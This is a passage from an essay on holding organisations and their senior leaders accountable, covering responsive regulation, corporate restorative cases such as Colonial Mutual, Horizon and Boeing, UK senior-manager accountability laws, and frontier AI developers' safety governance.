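In 2025 Mersey Care's leaders came under review themselves. Rafferty had retired, and his successor was Trish Bennett, who had worked at the trust since 2016. The chair was Rosie Cooper, who as a member of parliament had been instrumental in getting the Kirkup review set up. Bennett and Cooper asked for an assessment of the culture among senior leaders, and NHS England commissioned it, according to *NHS report slams 'toxic' Mersey Care leadership* (Webster, 2026).

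In November 2025, the reviewers described staff as "fearful, anxious and unable to speak openly" because of mistrustful relationships with senior management. They found that many people regarded the relationship between board leaders as dysfunctional, and listed favouritism and poor governance among the recurring problems. *'Divisive and toxic' culture found at trust*, an article in HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, quotes similar criticism.

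The findings became public only in July 2026, after a freedom of information request. Cooper had stepped down in 2025 for health reasons, and three other non-executives had left. The trust told Webster that it had acted swiftly to strengthen the board and now had a cohesive leadership team. In a message to staff, Mersey Care (2026) accepted that it had areas to improve and pointed to its progress towards a more just culture.

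The review was about senior leaders, so it doesn't show that nurses at Mersey Care are again afraid of discipline after an error. Many of the people involved were also different from those in 2016. But the fear the review described is close to what clinicians had told Rafferty roughly a decade earlier, and this time staff connected it with senior leaders. A programme can make managers treat nurses more fairly without making it safe for staff to challenge a director.

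The reviewers recommended that the trust "refresh board-level leadership" with people who had the right values and behaviour. In doing so, they answered the question "who", which the trust had taught its managers to avoid. Their answer is reasonable for a board, because directors are a large part of the system everyone else works in, and changing that system can mean replacing some of them.

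## Restorative justice and responsive regulation for companies

A regulator can penalise a company or its executives for refusing to put things right, which colleagues and facilitators inside an organisation usually cannot do. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite has worked for decades on combining that power with restorative meetings. In his approach, responsive regulation, the regulator begins with persuasion and escalates to sanctions if the company does not put things right.

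### The enforcement pyramid

Braithwaite and the Yale law professor Ian Ayres set out the approach in a 1992 book. They arranged a regulator's options in a pyramid, with the mildest and most frequently used at the bottom. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes how the steps run from explaining a rule's purpose to taking away a licence. The usual version has six levels, applied here to an invented nursing home with too few staff at night:

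| Level | What happens to the nursing home |
|---|---|
| 1. Persuasion | An inspector explains the danger to residents and asks the manager for a plan |
| 2. Warning letter | The regulator sets a deadline and states what will follow if the home misses it |
| 3. Civil penalty | The owner pays a fine |
| 4. Criminal penalty | Prosecutors take the owner to court |
| 5. Licence suspension | The home has to stop operating until it has enough staff |
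| 6. Licence revocation | The owner permanently loses the right to run the home |

The regulator normally starts at the bottom and moves up if the owner makes no genuine effort. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, Valerie Braithwaite (2007) adds that the regulator should move back down once the owner cooperates.

If an inspector's visit could lead to nothing worse, only managers who already wanted to comply would act on it. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that people have more reason to solve a problem cooperatively at the base of the regulatory pyramid when they can see that the regulator can escalate.

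The middle levels matter because regulators hesitate to use the top one. Closing a nursing home forces frail people to move, so the owner may doubt that the regulator will do it. Suppose the extra night staff would cost $200,000 and losing the licence would cost $5 million. If the owner sees only a 1 per cent chance of losing it, the expected loss is $50,000, and ignoring the inspector is cheaper than hiring the staff. If the regulator can also impose a $400,000 fine, and the owner sees an 80 per cent chance that it will, the expected loss from the fine alone is $320,000, so hiring the staff is cheaper.

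The evidence that very severe penalties prevent corporate crime is weak. Braithwaite (2020), in *Sexual Assault, Corporate Crime and Restorative Practices*, cites a review of 58 studies in which regulators that imposed higher average penalties were no better at preventing it. Regulators did better when they were more likely to detect offences and had a variety of measures to choose from. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes and found some connection between compliance and the chance of detection, but none between compliance and the likelihood or severity of punishment.

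This seems to undermine the claim that persuasion needs a tough sanction behind it. Braithwaite (2022), in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, replies that the penalty at the top has to be serious enough for people who could prevent the offence to take the milder measures below it seriously, but it doesn't have to make every offence unprofitable. The evidence is compatible with this view but doesn't prove it, because comparing average penalties cannot show what happens when a regulator has no serious penalty.

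### The accountability model

The problem of many hands makes it hard for prosecutors to prove a case against any one person in a large company. The company can more easily find out who was responsible, because it holds the records and can question its staff, but it may name a junior employee instead. Braithwaite describes companies that paid a "Vice President Responsible for Going to Jail" to take the blame for the board.

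Fisse and Braithwaite (1993), in *Corporations, Crime and Accountability*, proposed that the company should investigate but a court should judge the result. Brent Fisse is an Australian specialist in corporate criminal law. Their model works roughly as follows:

1. The authorities establish that the company broke the law.
2. The company investigates itself and names who was responsible at every level, including directors and executives.
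3. It proposes discipline, compensation and changes to prevent a repeat.
4. A court decides whether the investigation and the remedies are adequate.
5. If they are not, the court imposes sanctions.

The last two steps rest on reactive fault, which is blame for responding poorly to a harm. A court would consider whether the company acted in good faith and what it did to right the wrong.

The model is meant to reach everyone responsible, including outside firms such as auditors, but it doesn't require punishment for all of them. Some may lose their jobs or move to other work, while the company pays compensation. Directors can feel beholden to a chief executive, and one corporate leader told Fisse and Braithwaite that they could be the chief executive's "pet rocks". Pressure on the company gives such directors a reason to dismiss the chief executive.

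The weakness is that the company controls the investigation. If the chief executive chooses the investigators, they may hold her direct reports responsible but not her. *Corporations, Crime and Accountability* lists control of scapegoating among the tests a good model should pass, but a court can only control it by checking the company's findings. The court would need access to the original documents and a way for junior staff to dispute the company's account.

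*Profitable Misconduct* (2026) shows that reducing penalties for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can lead to more harm, by making misconduct more profitable. Suppose an illegal scheme earns $100 million, the full penalty is $150 million, and a company that confesses pays half. The company can run the scheme, confess, pay $75 million and keep $25 million. To remove that incentive, a court would have to make the company give up its gains before considering any discount. Managers' pay contracts, including their bonuses, also often undermine enforcement against both companies and managers.

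### Colonial Mutual and its Aboriginal customers

The best-known restorative case involving a company concerned Colonial Mutual, which had sold useless insurance policies in remote Aboriginal communities and collected the premiums from customers' welfare payments. It was one of several insurers accused of mis-selling that Australia's consumer and competition regulator, the Trade Practices Commission, was dealing with in the early 1990s. Braithwaite was then a part-time commissioner at the regulator.

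*Restoring the focus*, from the ANU College of Asia and the Pacific, gives Braithwaite's account of a case in which company officials attended restorative conferences with victims, local Aboriginal Community Councils and regulators. The executives later met insurance regulators and industry associations. The company agreed to investigate itself and to compensate 2,000 policyholders. It then dismissed 80 officials and introduced new internal controls, and the authorities changed several regulations, all without going to court.

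This is close to the accountability model, and much more than an apology. Braithwaite thinks the insurance cases produced tougher outcomes than criminal convictions would have. But he gives much of the credit to the threat of prosecution while executives were negotiating with the regulator, and says the prospect of individual executives being convicted probably helped too.

Braithwaite helped to oversee the case he describes, so an independent account would be stronger evidence. The 80 dismissals are also hard to interpret without knowing the officials' ranks. If most were sales staff, the company may have removed the people who sold the policies and kept those who set the sales targets.

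The regulator used the approach again with another insurer, Mercantile Mutual. The public register of its successor, the ACCC, lists the company's undertaking over pension policies sold to Aboriginal people. Yet similar selling returned, and the Financial Rights Legal Centre says Youpla, a funeral insurer, collected payments from First Nations families for 16 years through Centrepay, a government system for deducting bills from welfare payments. The centre blames governments and regulators for failing to protect these families over three decades.

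Colonial Mutual itself broke the law again. CompliNEWS's *CommInsure has been fined $700,000 in Australia for consumer protection failings* (2019) reports its conviction on 87 counts of offering insurance in unlawful, unsolicited phone calls. Almost 30 years had passed, and the company had become part of the Commonwealth Bank, so the conviction is weak evidence about whether the executives who met the policyholders were sincere. But it suggests that new owners and managers may not keep up reforms their predecessors agreed to.

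### Inspectors and nursing homes

A study of nursing homes offers more systematic evidence about how regulators should treat the people in charge. In the late 1980s, Australia replaced its detailed rules for the homes with standards based on the quality of residents' care. Government teams inspected 410 homes in 1987, and researchers interviewed the homes' directors.

Toni Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) also interviewed inspectors about their attitudes, then used the answers to predict how each home's compliance would change by a later inspection. They were testing Braithwaite's theory of reintegrative shaming, which holds that disapproval works best when it comes with respect. Inspectors could take three broad approaches:

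- A permissive inspector avoids expressing disapproval.
- A stigmatising inspector treats the manager as a bad person.
- A reintegrative inspector makes clear that the failing is unacceptable but treats the manager as someone able and willing to fix it.

Homes with reintegrative inspectors improved more than homes with permissive ones, and their advantage over homes with stigmatising inspectors was even larger. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994) reports that, across the 410 homes, compliance also improved more when managers and inspectors had a relationship of trust.

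Nobody assigned inspectors to homes at random, so the differences may have other causes. Inspectors were more distrustful and interventionist towards homes that seemed likely to slip into poor care, and those homes might have done worse under any inspector. Comparing the same home at two inspections reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The data on attitudes also came from interviews, and an inspector may behave differently when facing a defensive manager.

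The result may not carry over to large companies. The head of a nursing home hears the inspector's criticism in person and can often change the staffing the same week. At a company with thousands of employees, a site manager may meet the inspector while the executive who set the budget never hears the conversation. For respectful disapproval to work there, the regulator first has to bring that executive into the meeting.

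### The Post Office and the Horizon scandal

The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, the people who run its local branches, for theft and false accounting. The evidence came from Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting software, which could report shortfalls that didn't exist. Many sub-postmasters lost their homes and reputations, and some went to prison.

In July 2025 Sir Wyn Williams, the chair of the public inquiry, required the Post Office, Fujitsu and the government to report on plans for a restorative programme, according to Post Office Scandal's *Restorative Justice Council Subpostmaster report pt 1 arrives*. They gave the job to the Restorative Justice Council, an independent British organisation. The BBC's *Post Office justice measures could include special stamp for victims* reports that the council held events with more than a hundred victims to ask what they wanted.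 Sub-postmasters suggested a special stamp, partly to raise money for Lost Chances, a charity for the children of those affected.

Post Office's *Restorative Justice Council launches national independent programme for Horizon scandal* describes a programme planned to start in April 2026, which all three organisations will fund for an initial five years. Victims can ask to meet the organisations that harmed them. Those who don't want a meeting can exchange letters, attend listening sessions or get wellbeing support. The programme is voluntary, open to families and separate from compensation, so nobody has to meet an executive to be compensated.

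It is much less clear what executives are expected to do in the programme. In October 2025 the Department for Business and Trade wrote that all three organisations hoped to speak directly to postmasters. Neil Brocklehurst, the Post Office's chief executive, acknowledged that the organisation had caused "profound harm". The Restorative Justice Council's later review, *Putting Postmasters at the Centre of the Horizon Response*, credits the organisations with helping to prepare the programme but adds that there is more to do. Neither the council nor its funders appear to have named any Post Office or Fujitsu executive who has met postmasters through the programme. Privacy may be part of the reason, since postmasters may not want their meetings publicised.

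The Post Office's prosecutions ended about ten years before the programme began, and the leaders of that period have left. A current chief executive can apologise for the company and explain what it's doing now, but can't explain why earlier leaders kept prosecuting people. A voluntary programme can't make those leaders attend. The public inquiry could compel them to give evidence, so it was better suited to finding out what they knew.

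At Colonial Mutual, executives met customers while the company still faced possible prosecution and could change how it sold insurance. The Horizon programme followed years of denial, court cases and a public inquiry. It may still help people who want someone to listen or answer their questions, but it came too late to influence the decisions that harmed them.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

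Boeing's case tests the other half of Braithwaite's theory, that regulators should be ready to escalate when a company breaks its promises. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Boeing had changed MCAS, a flight control system that could push the aircraft's nose down, and pilots were unfamiliar with the changes.

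In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day, it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charge if a company keeps its promises for a set period. Two further agreements followed:

| Agreement | Main terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
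| Deferred prosecution, January 2021 | About $2.5 billion, mostly compensation for airlines, and a programme to prevent fraud | In May 2024 prosecutors found that Boeing had breached it |
| Guilty plea, July 2024 | A conviction, a further fine and an independent monitor | The judge rejected it in December 2024 |
| Non-prosecution, May 2025 | $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety and quality | The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 |

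The victims' families had no part in the first agreement. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) records that when their representative contacted the Justice Department in February 2020, officials replied that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. The department later apologised for what it called an internal miscommunication. In February 2023 the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, found that the department had violated the families' legal right to confer with prosecutors, but he left the agreement in place. The Texas Tribune's *Judge rejects bid by families of plane crash victims to throw out* (2023) reports that he also saw no factual support for the claim that Boeing remained a threat to public safety.

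On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to expire, a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors decided that Boeing had failed to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. The plea deal that followed fell through when O'Connor objected to how it treated diversity in choosing the monitor. According to Fortune (2025), the delay helped Boeing, which spent six months renegotiating with the government and avoided a guilty plea.

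Only one Boeing employee stood trial. Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot, faced fraud charges over what he had told the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022, though the acquittal doesn't show that executives were guilty. Prosecutors charged no senior executive, and after two crashes and three agreements, no criminal court has examined the executives' decisions. Under the accountability model, Boeing would have had to name everyone responsible, up to the board, before a court accepted its remedies.

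The families were divided over the 2025 agreement, but many objected that it let Boeing escape a conviction and that they had been misled about whether prosecutors could revive the case. When O'Connor dismissed the charge, he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026) but said he lacked the authority to reject it.

On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, ruled against the families. It held that a video call with prosecutors in May 2025 had satisfied the families' right to confer, and that prosecutors could still revive the charge if Boeing broke the new agreement. It also held that it had no power to decide whether dropping the case served the public interest.

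The ruling on the 2021 agreement is the most troubling for anyone who wants victims to have a say. In 2023 the same court called the families' request for a remedy premature. By 2026 it considered their challenge moot because Boeing's own breach had ended the agreement. In April 2026 the families asked the full court to review the decision, arguing that it lets companies exploit a loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

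Boeing paid a lot of money, and civil juries can still award damages. But after Boeing broke its first agreement, the government moved up the pyramid towards a conviction, then back down to a deal with no conviction and no independent monitor. Other companies learn from this that they can break a promise and negotiate another one. The later deal also falls well short of the five conditions for a binding repair, particularly independent checking and a say for the people harmed.

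In early 2025, Boeing's chief executive began a campaign to change the company's culture, with five new values and the message that change "starts with each of us". The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2025) argues in *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change* that this makes every employee responsible for something only the chief executive can do. He proposes a central safety office whose head reports directly to the chief executive. Employees would send written concerns to their supervisor, a more senior manager and that office at the same time, and the supervisor would have to reply to all of them.

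Hopkins also rejects a just culture for these reports. He wants Boeing to guarantee that it won't penalise the people who report or the people they report about, because employees who fear retaliation won't trust a company that keeps the right to discipline them. This guarantee could help bad news reach executives, but it would go too far as a general amnesty. An executive who ignored a serious warning shouldn't escape scrutiny just because the evidence came through the reporting system.

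### Capture, empty promises and unequal power

A regulator that meets the same executives year after year may start to see problems as they do. By 2019, a public inquiry into Australian banking had found that the undertakings financial regulators negotiated were consistently soft on crime. Prosecutors may also fear destroying a large employer. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after it was indicted over its work for Enron, and many innocent employees lost their jobs. American prosecutors made 18 deferred or non-prosecution agreements in the ten years before the collapse, and 419 between 2002 and 2016.

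Braithwaite proposes to counter regulatory capture by bringing in third parties, such as unions, consumer groups or victims, who can object when a regulator is too friendly. The Boeing families objected with the help of an experienced lawyer and a federal victims' rights law, but they could not change the outcome. Third parties therefore need some power of their own, such as a right to see the company's progress reports and to ask a court to enforce its promises.

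They also need help in the meetings. A remote community can't match an insurer's lawyers, so it mattered that Aboriginal councils and regulators took part in the Colonial Mutual conferences. If the executives in the room keep resisting, Braithwaite recommends inviting someone more senior before turning to punishment. As a regulator, he saw this work when a company's chief executive resisted. The board's chair came to a later meeting, was shocked by the chief executive's cover-up and fired him. This works only if the chair is willing to act, and it won't help if the board approved the misconduct.

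Sometimes the best party to approach is outside the company. Braithwaite cites research on oil pollution at sea, where rules aimed at shipping companies had almost no effect, but rules aimed at the firms that insured and certified the ships were 98 per cent effective. An owner can't easily operate without insurance and certification.

Companies can easily apologise and promise reforms if nobody checks the results. In Australian aged care, some consultants brought checklists, made a few visible improvements and surveyed residents before the effect wore off. Inspectors found the same problems on their next visit. Braithwaite would make companies publish evaluations of any reform they promised after an offence, so that residents, rival consultants and regulators could challenge the findings. Reforms are evaluated less often than they should be. In one set of 255 American deferred and non-prosecution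 agreements, only 55 involved an evaluation of whether the company's compliance programme worked.

Repeat offenders are the hardest cases for the theory. The drug company Pfizer signed a Corporate Integrity Agreement with the American authorities, offended again and signed another. It signed a third after whistleblowers revealed further offences, and later entered a deferred prosecution agreement over alleged corruption in eight countries. In 2020 prosecutors began investigating whether it had breached the deferred prosecution agreement as well. Braithwaite admits that it is difficult to present Pfizer as a success for restorative methods.

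He replies that companies that break their promises should face criminal enforcement, and that settling most cases by agreement frees prosecutors to concentrate on those companies. That is sound in principle, but a government is unlikely to stop buying from a company whose patents cover life-saving drugs, and Pfizer's executives presumably know it. A threat to remove or disqualify the executives responsible is more believable because the company can keep making medicines without them. The authorities must know who was responsible to carry out that threat, which is easier where the law has already assigned duties to named managers.

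## Laws that make a named senior person answerable in advance

Investigators usually start looking for the responsible executive after the harm, when memories have faded and everyone has a reason to blame someone else. Sometimes the search fails. In 1989 a crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool supporters, and the police blamed the fans. In Hansard's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2025), the record of a parliamentary committee, the MP Maria Eagle describes a new police watchdog report which found that ten senior officers, including the chief constable, should probably have faced charges of gross misconduct. None of them had been held accountable in the 36 years since the crush.

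Some laws give the duty to a particular person or post before anything goes wrong. This settles who has to explain a failure, but the laws also need a standard for judging whether that person did anything wrong.

### The accountable manager in aviation

European Union rules require every commercial airline to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that the airline can pay for all its activities and carry them out safely and legally. American rules call the same person the accountable executive, who must have the final say over operations and control the money and staff needed to run them. The managers of flight operations, crew training, ground operations and maintenance answer to the accountable manager.

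The accountable manager is usually the chief executive. EU guidance for maintenance companies has long allowed someone else to hold the role, but only if the regulator is satisfied that this person has direct access to the chief executive and enough funding for maintenance. A company can't comply by naming a head of safety who needs the finance director's approval for every new piece of equipment.

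Under a rule like aviation's, BP would have been wrong to name the head of its Texas City refinery, who could not reverse the whole budget cut. It would have had to look among the more senior executives who ordered the cut.

The rule assigns responsibility more effectively than it enforces it. A regulator can refuse to accept an accountable manager or restrict the airline's certificate, but the rule sets no test for when the manager is personally at fault. The rule's effect on safety is also hard to isolate because airlines adopted it alongside many other changes.

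### The Senior Managers Regime in British banking

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. This was the problem of many hands, and Parliament's answer was the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016 for banks and later spread to most financial firms. Two regulators enforce it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. It works in roughly this order:

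1. The firm gives each senior role to a named person, whom a regulator must approve.
2. It files a written statement of what that person is responsible for, and larger firms add a map of how the statements fit together.
3. If the firm later breaks a rule, the regulator looks up who was responsible for that part of the business.
4. The regulator must then show that this person failed to take the steps one could reasonably expect of someone in that position.
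5. If it succeeds, it can fine the person or restrict their future work.

Parliament originally wanted managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped this requirement before it took effect. Senior managers must also follow separate conduct rules. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2023), one of these rules similarly requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business meets regulatory standards.

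The PRA used that conduct rule against Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB. The bank's transfer of its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018 went badly wrong. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings* reports that the failure affected 5.2 million customers, some of whom waited more than six months for normal service. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, and in December 2022 the regulators fined it £48.65 million.

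The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Abarca himself £81,620 in April 2023. Its *Final Notice* (2023) set the fine at £116,600, before a 30 per cent discount because he settled. The Bank of England said he had not made sure that TSB kept reassessing its supplier's ability to do the work, or that it got enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the platform. It said he had also not thought hard enough about whether to investigate further before he reassured the board.

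Abarca could have done all three before the move, so the PRA could criticise him without relying on how it turned out. But the PRA would probably never have examined his work if the move had gone smoothly. Even with a written record of who was responsible, the fine came almost five years after the failure.

The case also shows how naming one person can narrow the inquiry. The supplier belonged to Sabadell, the Spanish bank that owned TSB, so Abarca was supposed to be checking on a sister company. TSB's board had approved the move, yet the regulators appear to have fined no other TSB executive. Macfarlanes, another law firm, notes in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* that the findings concerned Abarca's own conduct, and leaves open whether a senior manager could be liable for failings by more junior staff.

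### How many people the regime has punished

The regulators first fined a senior manager under the new rules in 2018, when Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, paid about £642,000 for trying to unmask a whistleblower. According to Macfarlanes, in April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into others covered by the regime. The firm expected more fines within two years, but few appear to have followed.

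The exact number of senior people penalised depends on what one counts. Some have lost their posts over dishonesty, which older rules already covered. Only a handful seem to have faced a penalty for how they managed a business, although the regime is now ten years old and covers tens of thousands of firms. This may be because managers have become more careful, or because regulators find these cases slow and hard to prove.

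Survey evidence supports the first explanation. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms that answered thought it was improving individuals' behaviour. Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026) describes a similar view in the industry, that the regime broadly works but involves too much administration. However, these are opinions that firms gave their regulator about its own rules. A better test would be to compare how often banks and insurers broke rules during the nearly three years when the regime covered banks but not insurers.

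### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government announced a review of the regime in December 2022, and the Treasury and both regulators published proposals in July 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that the two regulators finalised the first round of changes on 22 April 2026. Most took effect two days later. According to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), the changes include rules on criminal record checks, references, temporary cover for absent managers, and the statements of responsibilities themselves.

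The larger aim is to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). Most of the remaining changes depend on new legislation, which the government announced in May 2026. In *PS26/6* (2026), Forvis Mazars expects this legislation to take the Certification Regime out of primary legislation. The Certification Regime requires firms to confirm every year that less senior staff in risky jobs are fit to do them.

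None of this removes the basic duty on senior managers, and the certification change mostly concerns people below them. Cutting yearly checks on junior staff would even focus the regime on those with the most power. The statements of responsibilities need more care, because if a regulator finds after a failure that one is out of date, it must again search for the person responsible.

### Barring unfit NHS leaders

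Hospitals in England have moved more slowly than banks. The UK government's *Leading the NHS* traces the effort back to the 2013 inquiry into failings at Mid Staffordshire, after which the NHS introduced a "fit and proper person" test for directors. Employers applied the test themselves. In 2019, after Kirkup's report on Liverpool Community Health, the barrister Tom Kark reviewed the test and found a perception that poor managers were moving from one high-profile job to another. He wanted a body with the power to bar directors for serious misconduct. The government extended the test to leaders of other health organisations instead.

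The UK government returned to the idea of regulating NHS managers in a consultation that closed in February 2025. It reports that 92 per cent of responses supported regulation, as did 79 per cent of those from senior managers and leaders. People who answer a consultation are not a random sample, but most of the managers who responded supported regulation even though they had the most to lose.

The government then chose a statutory barring scheme for board directors and the people who report directly to them. The Health and Care Professions Council, which already regulates paramedics and physiotherapists, will run it. MiP's *Government unveils barring scheme for executive level managers* reports that the government may later extend the scheme to some less senior managers.

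The scheme has not started. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, expected a further three-month consultation on draft legislation in the second half of 2026, after which the council would have to write its rules and a code of conduct. In September 2026 the PSA (2026), which oversees the health regulators, still called the scheme "proposed".

Even once the scheme starts, it will do less than the banking regime to settle in advance who is responsible. It covers a layer of posts but doesn't specify which director answers for staffing or for checking the effect of a budget cut. At Liverpool Community Health, where the finance director was for a time responsible for clinical quality, a panel would still have had to work out who should have stopped the cuts. But the scheme could have prevented anyone found unfit from moving to another trust's board.

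### The Hillsborough law

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, commonly called the Hillsborough Law, deals with what officials do after a disaster. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), its main duty requires public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries, inquests and certain other investigations. They must come forward if they know something relevant, draw attention to what matters most and correct their own mistakes. The duty also covers some private companies, such as one whose faulty software harms the public as Horizon did.

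The person in charge of an authority has an extra duty to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that it complies with the duty of candour. Breaching the duty of candour is a crime if someone intends to obstruct the investigation or, for some parts of the duty, is reckless about obstructing it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A separate offence covers seriously improper attempts to mislead the public.

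In *Public Office (Accountability) Bill 2025* (2025), the campaigners at Hillsborough Law Now go further and argue for "command responsibility", which would make the chief executive responsible for carrying out the authority's duty. Without it, they think, a court will usually end up fining the authority, and taxpayers will pay. They say an existing duty of candour in healthcare has had a weak effect partly because it is enforced only against the organisation.

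They also doubt that anyone could enforce the reasonable steps duty, because a leader could satisfy it by deferring to lawyers. Their example is the former chief constable of Greater Manchester Police. His force gave the first inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing a false account of its response to the attack. He later accepted that this was a "very grave error", but blamed his lawyers and senior team.

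The minister, Alex Davies-Jones, replied in committee that a chief executive could already be prosecuted for not being candid, for going along with someone else's lack of candour, or for failing to take all reasonable steps. She thought the law should hold leaders to account for things they can do, and nobody can personally check hundreds of thousands of documents.

The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because the amendments before the committee differed. One would have made the chief executive guilty whenever the authority was, which could have convicted someone whose staff had deceived them. The campaign's version still required proof of intent or recklessness, so it would have protected a leader who had been deceived.

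The TSB case partly answers the campaigners' worry about lawyers, since Abarca could not avoid a penalty by relying on what others had told him. But the PRA is a specialist regulator and was imposing a fine. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a leader who followed legal advice can often raise some doubt about what they intended, so the campaigners are probably right that convictions of chief executives would be rare.

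The House of Commons unanimously approved the bill on 14 July 2026, with the reasonable steps duty still in it. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, attributes the earlier delay to a dispute about the intelligence services, which the bill now covers through a secure process for sensitive information. The House of Lords debated the bill on 1 September, when Alton (2026), in *The Hillsborough Bill*, spoke about the family of the 97th victim, who died in 2021. Lawless expected the bill to become law within weeks, but in late November UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page still listed it as being in the Lords.

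### Paperwork, power and recruitment

A manager who may have to prove that she acted reasonably will keep records. Some are useful to everyone, such as a note of her reasons written before the result is known. Others serve only to shift blame, such as a certificate that a supplier signs and nobody checks. Abarca gave TSB's board an assurance, and the PRA complained that he had little basis for it. Regulators can discourage blame-shifting records by asking what a manager did to test a document and giving no credit for merely having it on file.

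A named officer who lacks power is harder to protect. If a bank's chief risk officer objects to a plan and the chief executive overrules her, her statement of responsibilities could make her the scapegoat. Aviation rules avoid much of this problem by requiring the named person to control the money, and the Hillsborough bill does so by naming the person in charge. The banking regime names many people, including the chief executive, so the risk officer's position depends on whether the regulator examines both of them. She ought to be able to meet the standard by objecting in writing and taking the matter to the board. The chief executive then has to show that overruling her was reasonable.

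Good candidates may also turn down posts that carry this much personal risk. MiP's *Professional regulation* reports worries about extra fees and about double jeopardy, because a nurse who becomes a director could face two regulators over the same events. The government has considered applying the scheme only to managers without a clinical background, or having one regulator investigate first and pass cases on.

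Nobody seems to have counted the people who decline such jobs. The risk of putting candidates off is probably greatest at failing hospitals, which most need experienced leaders and where a new director is most likely to face a disaster that began before they arrived. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37*, on the training and regulation of NHS managers, describes the pressure on many staff, including managers, as relentless. A fair standard would have to consider what a director inherited and how long they had to fix it. But a hospital is better off without some of the people who would refuse a post because they might have to justify their decisions.

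### Reasonable steps and the substitution test

Both standards compare the manager with someone else who has the same job and the same information. The substitution test is whether a comparable peer would probably have done the same. The reasonable steps test is whether the manager did what one could fairly expect of a person in that post, and the FCA's guidance specifies that this person is a *competent* senior manager.

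The reasonable steps test works much better for executives than the substitution test. If every bank's technology chief accepted suppliers' promises without checking them, Abarca would have passed the substitution test, but he could still have failed to take reasonable steps. Learned Hand applied similar reasoning to the tugs without radios. The reasonable steps test also suits the way executives work because it can cover two years of supervision, as it did at TSB, whereas Reason's tree needs a single unsafe act. Executives can also be faulted under it for what they failed to find out, so they gain little by avoiding bad news.

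This test would be harsh for a nurse, who can't commission an audit or delay a shift until she has more staff, so frontline workers should keep the substitution test. Both tests apply the same standard, which is that people should use the control they have.

Dekker's objection still applies, though. Somebody has to interpret "reasonable", and in banking it is a regulator that was supervising the firm when it failed and may prefer to find the fault inside the firm. Reviewers also apply the test after a failure, when almost any further check looks like one a competent manager would have made. The wording of a standard is unlikely to prevent this hindsight bias.

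The banking duty also applies only if the firm has broken a rule. The chief executive in the invented AI case shortened her company's safety tests by amending its own policy. If the law only required developers to follow their own policies, the company would not have broken it, and a regulator could not hold her responsible. If the law required testing in proportion to the danger, and the company's two weeks of testing fell short, she would have to answer for what she did after her head of safety warned her.

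## Safety executives and board duties at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, each choose who answers for safety and describe the arrangement in a policy they can rewrite. They are not subject to anything like Britain's Senior Managers Regime. Company law gives their directors and officers a general duty to watch for serious risks, and newer AI laws require developers to explain how they govern themselves.

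### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The framework makes a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for carrying it out. The officer interprets the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, reviews major contracts and receives reports of non-compliance. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, sets out how Anthropic judges its models:

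1. Specialists on the staff assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months.
2. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in the draft.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead.
4. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors, what they decided.

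Naming two people in advance avoids much of the problem of many hands, but the policy's governance rules do not specify what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. If both must approve, the officer has a veto, though it may not last long if the chief executive can replace the officer.

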